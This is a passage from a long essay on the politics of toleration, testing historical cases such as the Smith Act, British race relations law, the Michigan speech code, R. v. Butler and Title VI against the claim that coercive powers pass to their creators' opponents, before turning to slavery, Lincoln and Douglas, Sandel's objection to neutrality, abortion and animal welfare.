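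Dees ranks each side's preferences in 1600 to show why a better guarantee would not have saved the truce. Each side most wanted the other to be tolerant on principle while keeping the peace itself only for the time being. Its second choice was for both to keep the peace for the time being. Toleration on principle by both sides came third, because each still believed that God wanted its own faith to prevail throughout France. An institution that made promises more reliable could have helped only if both sides had preferred principled toleration to the truce.

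England did better after the Toleration Act of 1689, although the act was limited. Dees compares the two countries and doubts that individual rights, elections or free markets can start people on the way to toleration, though they help once enough people are tolerant. In the segregated American South, for example, the market rewarded intolerance because a white restaurant owner who served Black customers would have lost the white ones.

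Dees gives more weight to the accidents of English history. The English had seen what persecution did to France, and most of their monarchs after 1689 supported toleration. England also had many sects. Voltaire thought that two religions there would have cut each other's throats, but that thirty lived in peace. Anglicans and Dissenters (Protestants outside the established church) shared an enemy in Louis XIV, and they began to trust each other as they worked together against him. Toleration then made further trust easier, which in turn made people more tolerant.

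Dees calls the change from toleration as a truce to toleration as a principle a conversion, because something other than argument has to bring it about. The conversion need not be drastic, since people can still hope that everybody will one day share their faith, as long as they come to accept persuasion as the only proper way to achieve it. On this account, Hill and River would probably learn more toleration from years of running the town's schools and flood defences together than from a good argument about book boards. They are at a disadvantage, though, because with only two factions, each can hope to win outright.

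The English example is also uncomfortable, as Dees acknowledges, because Anglicans and Dissenters were drawn together partly by their hostility to Catholics, who did not gain full political rights until 1829.

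## Powers later used by the other side

Hill's book board passes to River because the example is set up that way. According to Premise 3, real powers also pass to the other side, and opponents of speech codes and sedition laws cite a standard set of examples as evidence. An example fully supports the premise only if one side created a power, a rival later used it against that side under much the same wording, and the rival would probably not have had the power otherwise. Court records and parliamentary debates show that several of the best-known examples meet only one or two of these conditions.

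### Laws turned on people who welcomed them

Congress passed the Smith Act in June 1940, as Germany was overrunning France. The act made it a crime to advocate overthrowing the government by force, or to organise a group that did. Its sponsor, Howard Smith of Virginia, was a conservative Democrat hostile to trade unions, and its supporters had both communists and fascists in mind. In 1941 the Roosevelt administration used it for the first time, against leaders of the Socialist Workers Party, followers of Leon Trotsky who had influence among Minneapolis truck drivers. The First Amendment Encyclopedia gives the number convicted as 23, but the correct figure is 18. The bibliography of the Minnesota Historical Society's *Smith Act Trial* (2017) includes a defence pamphlet of 1944 called *Who Are the 18 Prisoners in the Minneapolis Labor Case?*

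The American Communist Party did nothing to defend its Trotskyist rivals when they were prosecuted under the Smith Act, and its own leaders later went to prison under the same law. The usual account is that the party applauded the prosecution of the Trotskyists. The encyclopedia reports that it supported the government, which was by then on the same side as the Soviet Union. But John Abt, a lawyer close to the party's leaders, recalled that the party kept silent while individual leaders spoke of a fifth column, in a passage quoted by the Trotskyists' own newspaper, The Militant. Truman's Justice Department indicted the Communist Party's national leaders in 1948, a jury convicted eleven of them the next year, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 1951.

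The wording of the Smith Act did not change between the Minneapolis trial and the later trial of Communists. But the Communists had not created the law, and Democratic administrations brought both prosecutions, so no power passed from one side to its opponents. Congress was also hostile enough to communism to pass another security law over Truman's veto in 1950, and it would probably have passed something like the Smith Act if none had existed. The first trial helped the second mainly because an appeals court upheld the Minneapolis convictions in 1943 and the Supreme Court declined to review them, so by 1948 prosecutors had a law that had already survived a challenge.

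A Labour government introduced Britain's Race Relations Act of 1965. According to the Law Gazette, the home secretary, Frank Soskice, told Parliament that it would be a tragedy if Britain began to distinguish between first- and second-class citizens. Section 6 (later read out in the House of Commons by the MP William Deedes, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates) made it a crime to use threatening, abusive or insulting words to stir up hatred of people because of their colour, race or origins. Every prosecution needed the attorney-general's consent.

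*Written testimony of Nadine Strossen* (Strossen, 2017) reprints a 1990 article from which many later writers have taken examples. In it, Nadine Strossen, a law professor who led the American Civil Liberties Union from 1991 to 2008, wrote that Black Power leaders were among the first people prosecuted under the British act. This is true, but the first defendant seems to have been a 17-year-old Irish-born labourer named Britton, whose case The Spectator (1966) described. An appeal court later quashed his conviction. In January 1967 a court in Devon sentenced Colin Jordan, a neo-Nazi leader, to eighteen months in prison. The legal website lagen.nu carries his complaint to the European Commission of Human Rights without naming him.

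In a speech in Reading in July 1967, Michael de Freitas, a Trinidad-born activist known as Michael X, told Black listeners to kill any white man they saw laying hands on a Black woman. Hansard's *Mr Michael de Freitas speech* records that two MPs asked the attorney-general about prosecuting him, and that the police were already investigating. In November a court sent him to prison for twelve months. The same month another court fined four speakers from a Black Power group over speeches in Hyde Park.

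According to the attorney-general in Hansard (1975), the government had prosecuted 19 people under section 6 in ten years. Courts had convicted 12, one of them wrongly, and sent four to prison. At least five of the 12 were Black or Asian, at a time when Black and Asian people made up about 2% of the population. That is a striking proportion, although it rests on two sets of speeches. Strossen's article also reports, from a book by Aryeh Neier, that the act was regularly used against trade unionists and anti-nuclear campaigners. That is unlikely, given only 19 prosecutions in a decade. The claim probably confuses section 6 with the Public Order Act of 1936, under which police banned marches by many kinds of groups. Geoffrey Bindman, who advised the official race relations bodies, explains that Parliament moved the incitement offence into that older act in 1976 and relaxed the requirement to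 prove intent. He met several attorneys-general and found them reluctant to prosecute anyone.

Again, the government that created the power also used it. Section 6 protected white people from the day it took effect, and ministers hardly needed it to prosecute Michael X, since inciting murder was already a crime. *Legislating against hatred* (2013) argues that the early prosecutions reflected an older concern with political violence as well as a wish to protect Black and Asian Britons. A government concerned mainly with order would have had no reason to exempt him.

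### The Michigan speech code

In 1987, after racist jokes aired on campus radio and flyers threatened minority students, Black students at the University of Michigan demanded that it suspend or expel students who committed racist acts. The university's policy, which took effect in May 1988, punished "stigmatizing or victimizing" anyone on grounds that included race, religion, sex and sexual orientation. Little more than a year later, a federal judge in *Doe v. University of Michigan* (Cohn, 1989) struck down the parts that restricted speech.

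Strossen wrote that white people had charged Black people with racist speech in more than twenty cases, and that the university had punished racist speech only twice, both times for speech by or on behalf of Black students. In *Let Them Talk*, an essay in The New Republic, the literary scholar Henry Louis Gates Jr. repeated the figure and added that the university had not punished any racist speech by white people.

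Judge Avern Cohn's opinion does not count complaints by race, and the figure of twenty comes from a single secondary source in Strossen's footnotes. The two punishments are better documented because they appear in an exhibit in the case. One student, who was Black, had used the term "white trash" in conversation with a white student. Another had told a dentistry class that, according to his Black roommate, minority students were not treated fairly in the course. The professor, who was Black, took this as an accusation of racism, and the student agreed to write a letter of apology. But Strossen's article also mentions an Asian-American student punished for a remark about Black people and several Jewish students punished for drawing a swastika on a blackboard, so "only two" is too low unless racist speech is defined very narrowly.

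The only student to face a full hearing was also Black, a social work student who had said in class that homosexuality was a disease he meant to treat. Gates presents the case as punishment for that opinion. According to Cohn, the panel declined to convict the student of harassment based on sexual orientation but found him guilty of a separate charge of sexual harassment. Cohn still thought the university was wrong to make him answer at a hearing for things said in an academic discussion.

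It is well established that the code was used against minority students, and that one of them was treated more harshly than anyone else. Whether they were more likely to face complaints than white students is unknown, since that would require knowing the race of everyone accused. Unlike the Smith Act, the code gave the other side a power it would not otherwise have had. White students could hardly have persuaded the university to adopt such a code for their own protection, but the campaign against racism gave them one. Not all the campaigners had wanted it in that form. One student group opposed the policy because it did not define racism, and wanted a definition that covered only the acts of white people against people of colour.

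Some supporters of speech codes hoped to prevent such reversals with one-sided wording. Charles Lawrence, a law professor, proposed that codes should not protect members of dominant majority groups. Strossen asked who would be dominant at Howard, a historically Black university, or at the law school of Yeshiva, a Jewish university. Gates asked the same kind of question about poor white Appalachians and predicted that, under such a rule, Black women in Chicago would soon be in court for insulting a Polish policeman. Whoever applies the rule decides which groups it protects, so the two sides would still fight over which groups count as dominant.

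In 1974 Britain's National Union of Students resolved to stop "openly racist and fascist organizations" from speaking on campuses, with the far-right National Front in mind. The next year some students decided that Zionism was a form of racism and used the resolution to disrupt speeches by Israelis, including the ambassador. The union repealed the resolution in 1977, according to Strossen.

### Canada's obscenity ruling

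The story told about *R. v. Butler* is that feminists won a stricter pornography law and the police used it first on lesbians. The Supreme Court of Canada decided the case on 27 February 1992. Robertson (1992) explains in *Obscenity* that the court held the criminal code's ban on obscenity to be a justified limit on free expression. Under the court's new reading, material could be obscene only if it combined sex with violence or degrading treatment. The reason for the ban changed from protecting decency to preventing harm to society, especially to women's equality.

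The Women's Legal Education and Action Fund (LEAF) had argued for this reading, and Herland's review of *Bad Attitude/s on Trial* notes that the American law professor Catharine MacKinnon helped write its brief. Human Rights Watch's *Canada's Anti-Pornography Ruling* traces the argument to MacKinnon and the writer Andrea Dworkin, who regarded pornography as a form of sex discrimination. On 30 April the police laid the first obscenity charges since the ruling, against Glad Day, a gay bookshop in Toronto, for selling *Bad Attitude*, a magazine by and for lesbians. In 1993 a judge applied the new test and convicted the shop. Later that year customs officers detained two of Dworkin's books.

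All this happened, but the feminists had not created the power. Parliament had passed the obscenity provision in 1959, and customs officers had been seizing gay books for years before *Butler*. Little Sister's, a gay bookshop in Vancouver, had sued over such seizures in 1990. BCCLA (1999), a brief from the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association in that case, cites the trial judge's finding that customs had a high error rate on the shop's orders. It also describes the memorandum officers used, which treated any depiction of anal penetration as obscene. Justice Department lawyers had advised in 1992 that this was wrong, but customs did not correct the memorandum until September 1994, a few days before the trial. On that point, *Butler* should have helped gay bookshops, and the officers were at fault for ignoring it.

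The seizure of Dworkin's books is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Freedom to Read's *Pornography* attributes the seizure to conflicting interpretations of the ruling, and reports that customs released both books after press coverage, without an appeal. Dworkin and MacKinnon replied that officers had been following customs' old standards. In its *Submission on Canadian Customs' Seizure of Lesbian and Gay Materials* (1994), LEAF complained to the minister that customs was thwarting the purpose of *Butler* and singling out gay and lesbian bookshops.

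Glad Day's conviction, however, did rest on the new test. Taylor, in *Gay and Lesbian Pornography and the Obscenity Laws in Canada*, argues that officials and judges continued to target gay and lesbian material disproportionately after the ruling, while Busby (2014), in *LEAF and Pornography*, looked for ways sexual minorities could use the same reasoning in their favour. Most likely, police who already distrusted gay bookshops kept doing what they had done before, now with a more respectable justification. LEAF was wrong to trust the police, officials and judges who would apply its principle.

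### Powers that changed hands

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money, and lets the government cut off funding to violators. Its main targets were segregated schools and hospitals in the South. In 1988 a Democratic Congress overrode President Reagan's veto and extended the ban to every part of a university that takes any federal funds. Officials of both parties also widened the meaning of discrimination. From 1994 the Education Department held that a university could break the law by tolerating a racially hostile environment, and in 2004 it extended this protection to Jews, Muslims and Sikhs as ethnic groups.

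The department's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) said in a letter closing an investigation of the University of Michigan during Joe Biden's presidency that a university must take reasonable steps to eliminate a hostile environment once it knows or should know of it. OCR judges whether the university's response was "reasonable, timely, and effective", which gives officials considerable discretion. In 2017, Strossen had complained to Congress that OCR's similar rules on sexual harassment were pushing universities to punish lawful speech.

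In 2025 the Trump administration used these powers against prominent universities, accusing them of tolerating antisemitism and favouring minorities. It cancelled about $400 million of Columbia's grants and contracts in March, and in July Columbia agreed to pay more than $200 million to settle. Harvard refused a list of demands covering its hiring, admissions and the range of opinion in its departments, and the government froze $2.2 billion of its funding. Supporters of the policy answered that the government was enforcing civil rights law as written for Jewish students whom the universities had failed to protect, and some of those students agreed.

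Courts that reached the merits mostly ruled for the universities. In September 2025 a federal judge, Allison Burroughs, held that the government had punished Harvard for its speech and ignored the procedure Title VI requires. The government appealed in December. In November Judge Rita Lin, in California, barred the government from fining the University of California or cutting its funds without following that procedure. But in June another judge had dismissed a suit by professors' unions over the government's treatment of Columbia, because Columbia itself had not sued. In August the Supreme Court voted five to four to let the National Institutes of Health keep cancelling research grants while a case continued, reasoning that disputes over the money belonged in a different court.

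Liberals built most of the government's power under Title VI over conservative objections, and conservatives later used it against institutions that liberals run. The statute had hardly changed, although officials' reading of it had. The administration kept the parts it found convenient, such as the investigators and the hostile environment doctrine, but skipped the statute's safeguards, which require a hearing, a formal finding, a report to Congress and a funding cut-off limited to the programme at fault. Universities therefore faced a larger power than the one Congress had created.

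It is harder to say whether the administration would have had this power without Title VI. A new statute would have needed sixty votes in the Senate, and Republicans had 53 seats. But universities have depended on federal research money since the Second World War, and the administration also relied on a general rule that agencies may end grants that no longer fit their priorities. It could probably have frozen the grants without Title VI, but with a much weaker case.

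The independent counsel law is a clearer example, although it concerned the investigation of officials, not the enforcement of morality. In 1978, after the Watergate scandal, a Democratic Congress passed a law that let a panel of judges appoint prosecutors whom the president could not easily dismiss. One of the first investigated a Democrat, Jimmy Carter's chief of staff, and cleared him. The law hurt Republicans more. Lawrence Walsh spent over six years investigating the Reagan administration's secret sale of weapons to Iran, and brought a new charge against a former defence secretary a few days before the 1992 election. Republican senators blocked the law's renewal, and it lapsed that December.

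Democrats revived the independent counsel law in 1994, and President Clinton signed it. Within weeks, the panel of judges that chose independent counsels appointed Kenneth Starr, a former official in Republican administrations, to investigate Clinton's property dealings. Starr's inquiry moved on to Clinton's affair with a White House intern and led to his impeachment in 1998. By the next year both parties had turned against the law. Starr himself advised the Senate not to renew it, and in June 1999 Congress let it lapse for good.

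The Democrats would have done better not to revive the independent counsel law after Republicans killed it in 1992. Clinton would have faced an inquiry even without the law, because his attorney-general, Janet Reno, had appointed a prosecutor to look into his dealings several months before it returned, though that prosecutor answered to her. The parties eventually agreed to do without the power, as the model of alternating power would predict for two sides that expect to take turns, but only after it had hurt them both.

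### A speech law that has stayed in place

Section 130 of Germany's criminal code bans incitement to hatred. The West German parliament adopted its modern form in 1960, after vandals painted swastikas on a synagogue in Cologne and many others imitated them. Parliament extended it to cover Holocaust denial in 1994, glorification of Nazi rule in 2005, and denial of certain other genocides and war crimes in 2022. Christian Democrats and Social Democrats have replaced each other in office several times since 1960, and neither has used the law to silence the other.

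Germany's incitement law has been used against people parliament did not have in mind. A court in Krefeld convicted a pacifist of incitement for displaying a car sticker that called soldiers murderers, and the Federal Constitutional Court overturned the conviction in 1994. More recently, prosecutors have charged opponents of Covid vaccination who wore yellow stars like those the Nazis forced on Jews, and courts have disagreed about whether this was a crime. Most defendants, however, have been the far-right agitators and Holocaust deniers the law was written to punish.

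Germany's courts have not always enforced insult laws evenly. Strossen's article cites research on an earlier German law that punished insults. Under the Empire and afterwards, the country's highest court refused to apply it to insults against Jews as a group, while it protected large landowners, Christian clergy and army officers. The law did not protect Jews as a group when judges did not sympathise with them.

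The modern law has lasted largely because the main parties agree about its central target, Nazi incitement. By the test of whether a rule would survive a change of government, the ban belongs to neither of them. Its record therefore shows only that a speech law can pass between rivals for sixty years without becoming a weapon if they share the view it enforces. No party that rejected that view ran a justice ministry in the law's first six decades, so the law did not face the kind of succession that Hill has to fear from River. Germany also relies on banning hostile parties to prevent such a succession, and those bans raise questions of their own.

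### How one step makes the next easier

People who tell these stories often call them slippery slopes, and critics often reply that a slippery slope is a fallacy. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), by the law professor Eugene Volokh, offers a way to settle the matter case by case. It defines a slippery slope as a situation in which decision A, which you may like, materially raises the chance that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose. What matters is whether those people will draw a line between the two, not whether a sensible line can be drawn. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, another study of these arguments, likewise treats the first step as making the next more likely, not inevitable.

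One way a first measure can lead to a second is by making it cheaper. Volokh's example is a plan to put police cameras on street lamps. Suppose 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras whose recordings the police soon erase, and 60% want permanent archives and software that recognises faces. Suppose also that 30% of each of the last two groups think any cameras cost too much. A proposal for the full system gets 70% of 60%, or 42%, and fails. A proposal for the modest system gets that 42% plus 70% of 20%, or 56%, and passes. Once the cameras are up, their cost is no longer an objection, and the full system wins with 60%, so the people who voted for only modest cameras have helped bring about the result they most wanted to avoid.

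Title VI fits this pattern. By 2025 the government already had a civil rights office and a complaints procedure, so it did not have to persuade anyone to pay for them. It also had decades of signed promises from universities to comply. Volokh adds that one law can reduce the legal obstacles to enforcing another. For example, if the government later banned guns, a register of gun owners might give the police grounds to search particular houses. Similarly, the 1943 ruling on the Smith Act lowered the legal risk of prosecuting Communists.

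A lightly enforced ban can also lead to strict enforcement. Some people who would rather keep marijuana legal may still think an ignored ban is worse than a strict one. In Volokh's example, a strict ban gets only 50% of the vote if marijuana is legal, short of the 55% he assumes a change needs. A lightly enforced ban gets 60%. Once it is in place, 60% prefer strict enforcement to a law that everyone ignores. In the same way, evasion of a book board's removals could lead to penalties for librarians.

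Laws may also change what people think. Volokh argues in *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* that people tend to assume an existing law probably has a sound reason behind it, and then accept other proposals that rest on the same reason. After officials had treated hostile speech as a kind of discrimination for thirty years, the claim that universities must suppress hostile speech about Israel no longer sounded new. This explanation is plausible but hard to test. In *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes*, Volokh also describes first steps that alter the balance of power, such as changes in who may vote.

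In ordinary conditions, adopting a modest policy does not lead to a more extreme one. If 30% of voters want no cameras, 40% want modest ones and 30% want the full system, and everyone prefers the middle position to the opposite extreme, the moderates can vote with one side to get modest cameras and with the other to block the full system. A slippery-slope warning therefore needs to identify people who would oppose the full system today but support it once modest cameras were in place.

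The order of events also does not show that an earlier step caused a later one. Volokh's *Slippery Slope Arguments* reports that a health official in Princeton, New Jersey, denied in 1993 that restricting cigarette machines would lead to a total ban on smoking in public places. The official's commission later banned smoking in restaurants and taverns. But opinion was turning against smoking across the United States in those years, so the ban might well have come without the restriction on cigarette machines.

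Several of the famous cases can be explained without a slippery slope. The original texts already allowed a prosecutor to charge Michael X and a white student to complain about a Black one. Lawmakers did not read the wording closely enough to see how an unfriendly reader could use it, a mistake that careful drafting can partly prevent. The later uses of Title VI are harder to guard against, because legislators could not have foreseen them from the 1964 text.

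Fear of a slippery slope can also do harm. If enough people who favour A reject it because they fear it will lead to B, society loses A even though most people want it. Volokh's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* suggests pairing a proposal with one that the other side supports, so that neither side appears to be winning. Anyone who concludes from the events of 2025 that Congress should never have passed Title VI also has to weigh the law's effect on segregated schools.

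### Would opponents have built it anyway?

The transfer argument blames Hill for what River does with the board, but Hill is responsible only for the difference its own decision makes. The earlier figures show how large that difference has to be. Hill is certain that it is right, an enforced truth is worth 10 to it, an enforced error costs it 15, and the two sides alternate in office. Suppose River would use an inherited board in 90% of its terms, and would create one of its own in 60% of them if Hill had left none. Building the board then gives Hill 10 in its own term and adds only

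(0.90 − 0.60) × 15 = 4.5

to the harm it expects in River's term. Hill comes out 5.5 ahead. With these figures the transfer argument works only if building the board raises River's chance of having one by more than 10 ÷ 15, or about 67 percentage points. If an enforced error costs 40, a rise of 25 points is enough.

American laws against wearing masks in public allow a rough comparison between places that kept an old power and places that repealed it. Many states passed these laws to weaken the Ku Klux Klan. Gates quotes the law professor Mari Matsuda, who reported that California had used one to prosecute Iranian students who covered their faces while protesting against the Shah. In 2024 Ohio's attorney-general warned masked pro-Palestinian protesters that they could face felony charges under a 1953 law aimed at the Klan. New York had repealed its own mask law in 2020, but Nassau County,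 on Long Island, passed a new ban in August 2024. Because Nassau could create within months the kind of power that Ohio's officials had inherited, the earlier law made little difference to anyone whose opponents held a firm local majority.

Inheriting a power from the other side matters more when the power is hard to create. A county legislature with a safe majority can pass a mask ban in an afternoon, but a party with 53 senators cannot rewrite the Civil Rights Act. The habits and institutions around a power take even longer to create. This suggests that the argument that opponents may inherit a power is strongest against powers that need a rare political opportunity to build, and weak against those that any majority can enact quickly.

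### How much the cases prove

The table sets the cases against the conditions for full support of premise 3.

| Power | Did a rival of its builders come to control or use it? | Had the wording changed? | Would its users have had such a power anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith Act | No, the same party prosecuted both groups | No | Probably, by 1950 |
| Race Relations Act, section 6 | No, the same government used it | No | Yes, for the speech by Michael X |
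| Michigan speech code | In part, through complaints by white students | No | No |
| Canadian obscenity law | No, the same police and customs service used it | Only in the courts' reading | Yes |
| Title VI funding conditions | Yes | Hardly, but officials' reading had | In part |
| Independent counsel law | Yes | Very little | In part |
| German incitement law | Not against the builders | Yes, parliament widened it | Yes, since both main parties supported it |

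Only two of the seven cases are clear transfers between political opponents, and both come from the United States, which has two closely matched parties. They are enough to support premise 3, which claims only that a power may pass to its creators' opponents, but they don't show how often this happens. Writers on free speech collected most of these cases because they turned out badly, and there is no similar collection of laws that kept working as intended. Estimating the frequency would require a list of such powers compiled without regard to outcome. Premise 1 lacks a similar count of moral laws.

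The four most famous stories also rest on fewer independent sources than they appear to. Gates took his account of the enforcement at Michigan from Strossen, who took the figure of twenty complaints from someone else, so the three citations amount to one piece of evidence. Strossen took much of the British material from a single book. Another of Strossen's examples, the prosecution of Émile Zola for accusing the French army of framing the Jewish officer Alfred Dreyfus, is historically accurate. But the law used against Zola protected the army's reputation and was not passed to protect minorities, so the case is not evidence of what happens to laws that were passed for that purpose.

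The cases do support a claim that premise 3 leaves out, which is that a power can harm the people it was meant to protect without any change of government. This happened in London, Ann Arbor and Toronto because the officials who applied the power had other priorities or simply followed its wording. Hill may therefore have reason to worry about its own board even before River wins an election. For example, Hill's appointees could remove a novel that Hill's voters love because of a frank chapter.

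## Slavery, civil rights and movements hostile to toleration

If Hill and River both give up the book board, the worst result is probably a few bad books on the library's shelves. The case against enforcing moral views looks much weaker when leaving people alone means leaving some of them enslaved, or leaving a movement free to end toleration for everyone else.

### Douglas, Lincoln and local choice

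In 1854 Senator Stephen Douglas of Illinois steered the Kansas–Nebraska Act through Congress. The act repealed a ban on slavery in a large part of the western territories and let the settlers of each territory decide whether to allow slavery, which Douglas called popular sovereignty. In 1858 he defended the policy in seven debates with Abraham Lincoln, who was seeking his Senate seat.

Much of what Douglas said would fit into a modern defence of toleration. He told a crowd at Quincy that people in the slave states had consciences of their own and were "accountable to God and their posterity, and not to us". He declined to discuss the morals of Missouri's voters. He thought such a large and varied country could stay united only if each state ran its own institutions, and that trying to make them uniform would set North against South. War came within three years, so the warning was not foolish.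 Douglas also kept to his principle when it meant breaking with a president of his own party. In 1857 he opposed a pro-slavery constitution that most settlers in Kansas had rejected, though he added that he did not care whether they voted slavery down or up.

Lincoln responded to that remark at Alton. He argued that people who see nothing wrong in slavery can say it, but nobody who thinks slavery wrong can logically say "he don't care whether a wrong is voted up or voted down". This refutes indifference but not toleration, since a tolerant person does care and leaves the wrong alone for some other reason.

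Lincoln had made a better argument at Peoria in 1854. He said that a white man who governs himself practises self-government, but one who also governs another man without his consent is a despot. He admitted that this depended on whether the Black man was a man, since if he was not, his owner could do as he liked with him. Popular sovereignty therefore settled the question it was meant to leave open, because the settlers voted and the people they might enslave did not. Douglas's answer, which he gave in the first debate, was that white men had made the government for the benefit of white men and their posterity.

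Local choice did not keep the peace either. It made the local majority worth fighting over, and armed Missourians crossed into Kansas to vote. About fifty-five people died in the fighting there before the Civil War.

Lincoln wanted Congress to keep slavery out of the territories, but he claimed no power to abolish it in the states that already had it. In the same series of debates in which he argued against slavery, he told an audience at Charleston, Illinois, that he had never favoured the social and political equality of the races. He was wrong about equality although he was right about slavery, which is some reason for caution even about a side that has the main question right.

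### Sandel's objection to neutral government

In *Democracy's Discontent* (1996), the philosopher Michael Sandel used the Lincoln-Douglas debates to argue against the idea that government should stay neutral between moral views. He pointed out that Douglas, like defenders of neutrality, asked citizens to set a moral disagreement aside for the sake of political agreement. Most people now think Douglas was wrong to ask this. Sandel argued that whether it is reasonable to set a moral question aside depends partly on which answer is true, so a government cannot decide to be neutral about slavery without first taking a view of it.

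Rawls replied in 1997 that his theory supports Lincoln's position because slavery denies basic liberties that any reasonable constitution protects, which makes Douglas's position unreasonable. Sandel had already raised a problem for this reply in a 1994 review of *Political Liberalism*. Rawls drew his shared principles from the political culture of a democracy, and the American constitution of 1858 protected slavery. It obliged free states to return fugitives and gave slave states extra seats in Congress for the people they enslaved. A citizen who looked only for common ground might have found more of it with Douglas. But Lincoln could cite the Declaration of Independence, which most of his audience revered.

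Sandel argues that a case for restraint has to include a moral argument about the matter in dispute, though he does not conclude that majorities may enforce whatever they think right. His argument is a problem for anyone who defends restraint by refusing to say who is right. It is less of a problem for the error argument, because a person can call slavery a great wrong and still ask what will happen if those who hold power are mistaken about it, as they usually were in the United States before 1861.

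### Enforcement in the service of slavery

Slavery existed because governments enforced it. State laws made people property and punished them for running away, and several states made it a crime to teach them to read. Under the federal Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, a marshal could order bystanders in free states to help with a capture, and anyone who hid a fugitive faced up to six months in prison. The official who heard the case received ten dollars for sending the accused into slavery and five for releasing them.

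Slavery's defenders also suppressed arguments against it. In the summer of 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society mailed tens of thousands of pamphlets and newspapers to prominent people in the South. A mob in Charleston, South Carolina, broke into the post office and burned the papers in front of a large crowd. The postmaster general, Amos Kendall, thought he had no legal authority to exclude such papers from the mail, but he refused to order their delivery. He wrote that people had an obligation to the laws but "a higher one to the communities in which we live". Southern postmasters kept withholding abolitionist mail for years.

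President Andrew Jackson then asked Congress to ban "incendiary" publications from the southern mails. John C. Calhoun, the leading defender of slavery in the Senate, objected. He warned that if Congress could decide that a publication was incendiary, a later Congress could decide that it was not and force the South to accept it. Calhoun wanted each state to judge for itself instead and federal postmasters to obey, but the Senate voted down his bill as well. His warning is the transfer argument in its pure form. Its logic is sound even though Calhoun, who was certain of his cause, used it to defend slavery, and his opponents did control Congress within thirty years.

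In May 1836 the House of Representatives resolved to set aside every petition about slavery without discussion. John Quincy Adams, a former president who had returned to Congress, fought this "gag rule" until the House repealed it in December 1844. Many northerners who had taken little interest in slavery signed petitions in those years because they resented losing the right to petition.

A rule against enforcing one side's morality would have helped the abolitionists in the 1830s. They had no prospect of enforcing their own views, and they needed the mail and the right to petition to persuade anyone. Southern slaveholders held the presidency for about fifty of the seventy-two years from 1789 to 1861. The argument runs into difficulty once the abolitionists and their allies could win, because they then had to decide whether persuasion was enough.

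### Abolition and the cost of waiting

War and federal power, rather than persuasion, freed the four million people enslaved in the American South. Secession and war gave Lincoln the opportunity to proclaim emancipation in rebel territory in 1863, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery throughout the country in December 1865. Several defeated states ratified it under pressure from the federal government.

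The American Civil War killed about 700,000 people. If each would otherwise have lived forty more years, the war took 28 million years of life. If slavery had instead lasted until 1888, when Brazil became the last country in the Americas to abolish it, four million people would have spent another 23 years enslaved. That is 92 million years in slavery, without allowing for population growth. By this rough estimate, the war did less harm than continued slavery would have done if a year in slavery is at least about three tenths as bad as a year of life lost.

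The sum leaves out the wounded and the many freed people who died of disease in wartime camps. It also makes the war look like the abolitionists' choice, but the Confederacy fired first, even though Congress had just offered the slave states the Corwin Amendment, which would have protected slavery where it existed. Enforcement did not always kill so many people. In 1833 Parliament passed a law that freed about 800,000 people in Britain's colonies and paid their owners £20 million. Lincoln offered compensation to the slave states that had stayed in the Union, but they turned it down.

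Events after the war further support the objection. Congress banned racial discrimination in inns, theatres and public transport in 1875, and the Supreme Court struck the ban down eight years later. Federal troops had stopped protecting Black voters in the South by then, and southern states spent the next two decades writing segregation into law. Mobs lynched more than three thousand Black Americans between the 1880s and the 1960s, and local juries almost never convicted anyone for it. In Barrett and Schmidt's terms, this was a moral false negative that lasted about eighty years.

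Congress passed a broader ban in the Civil Rights Act of 1964, after southern senators had held it up for sixty working days. The act covered restaurants, hotels, employers and any programme that took federal money. Some of it only overrode existing enforcement, since many southern cities had required restaurants to segregate. But it also forced owners who wanted to turn Black customers away to serve them. The Atlanta motel owner Moreton Rolleston argued that this was involuntary servitude, which the Thirteenth Amendment forbids. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, and held that a law regulating commerce was no less valid because Congress was "legislating against moral wrongs".

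After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the share of Black pupils in the South who went to mostly white schools rose from about 2% in 1964 to about 36% in 1972, as federal officials threatened to withhold money and judges ordered districts to integrate. The act's supporters accepted exemptions for private clubs and for boarding houses with no more than five rooms to let where the owner lived on the premises. The act also did not require anyone to change their opinion of Black people or stop expressing it.

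In 2025 the Trump administration used Title VI, the funding provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, against universities. Someone who foresaw and deplored this in 1964 would probably still have voted for the act. The transfer argument describes a harm to weigh against a power's benefits, and sometimes the benefits are greater.

The formula for the error argument gives the same result. If enforcing a truth does ten times as much good as enforcing an error does harm, a side needs only about a 9% chance of being right to justify enforcement. By this reasoning, a legislator in 1850 who thought it merely possible that Black people had the same claim to freedom as white people should have voted to free them. Premise 4, that an enforced error does more harm than an unenforced truth, is therefore false as a general claim, though it may hold for library books and most questions of private conduct.

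### Who counts as harmed

Defenders of the argument usually reply that abolition stopped some people from injuring others, which Mill's harm principle allows. They therefore hold that slavery was never a question of private morality and that abolishing it does not count as enforcing one side's view.

That reply works only if enslaved people count as the "others" whom the harm principle protects. In the *Dred Scott* case of 1857, Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote that at the founding Black people had "no rights which the white man was bound to respect". Calhoun and other defenders of slavery even claimed that it benefited the enslaved. Anyone who believed either claim could accept the harm principle and still keep slaves. The principle condemns slavery only when combined with a moral view that, in 1850, only one side held.

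Opponents of abortion make a similar argument. They hold that a fetus is a person, so a law that permits abortion leaves out a class of victims, as the law of slavery did. Sandel accepts part of this, arguing that a government cannot be neutral about abortion without assuming that the Catholic teaching on the fetus is false. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson challenged the comparison in 1971. She imagined a person who is kidnapped and wakes up connected to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use that person's kidneys for nine months. Although the violinist is certainly a person, Thomson thought nobody was obliged to stay connected. Unlike a ban on slavery, which ends an owner's claim to someone else's body, a ban on abortion takes away a woman's control of her own. Thomson's example fits some pregnancies better than others, because most do not result from force. Since 2022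 American law has left abortion largely to the states. This is Douglas's solution, and neither side accepts it as final, for a reason similar to Lincoln's.

The same question arises over the treatment of animals. In 2018 California's voters banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in pens too small to turn around in. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 2023. Farmers in Iowa, who had no vote in California, now have to change their pens or lose a large market. Whether pigs matter morally determines whether the law is a modest step against cruelty on an enormous scale or one state's squeamishness imposed on another's farmers.

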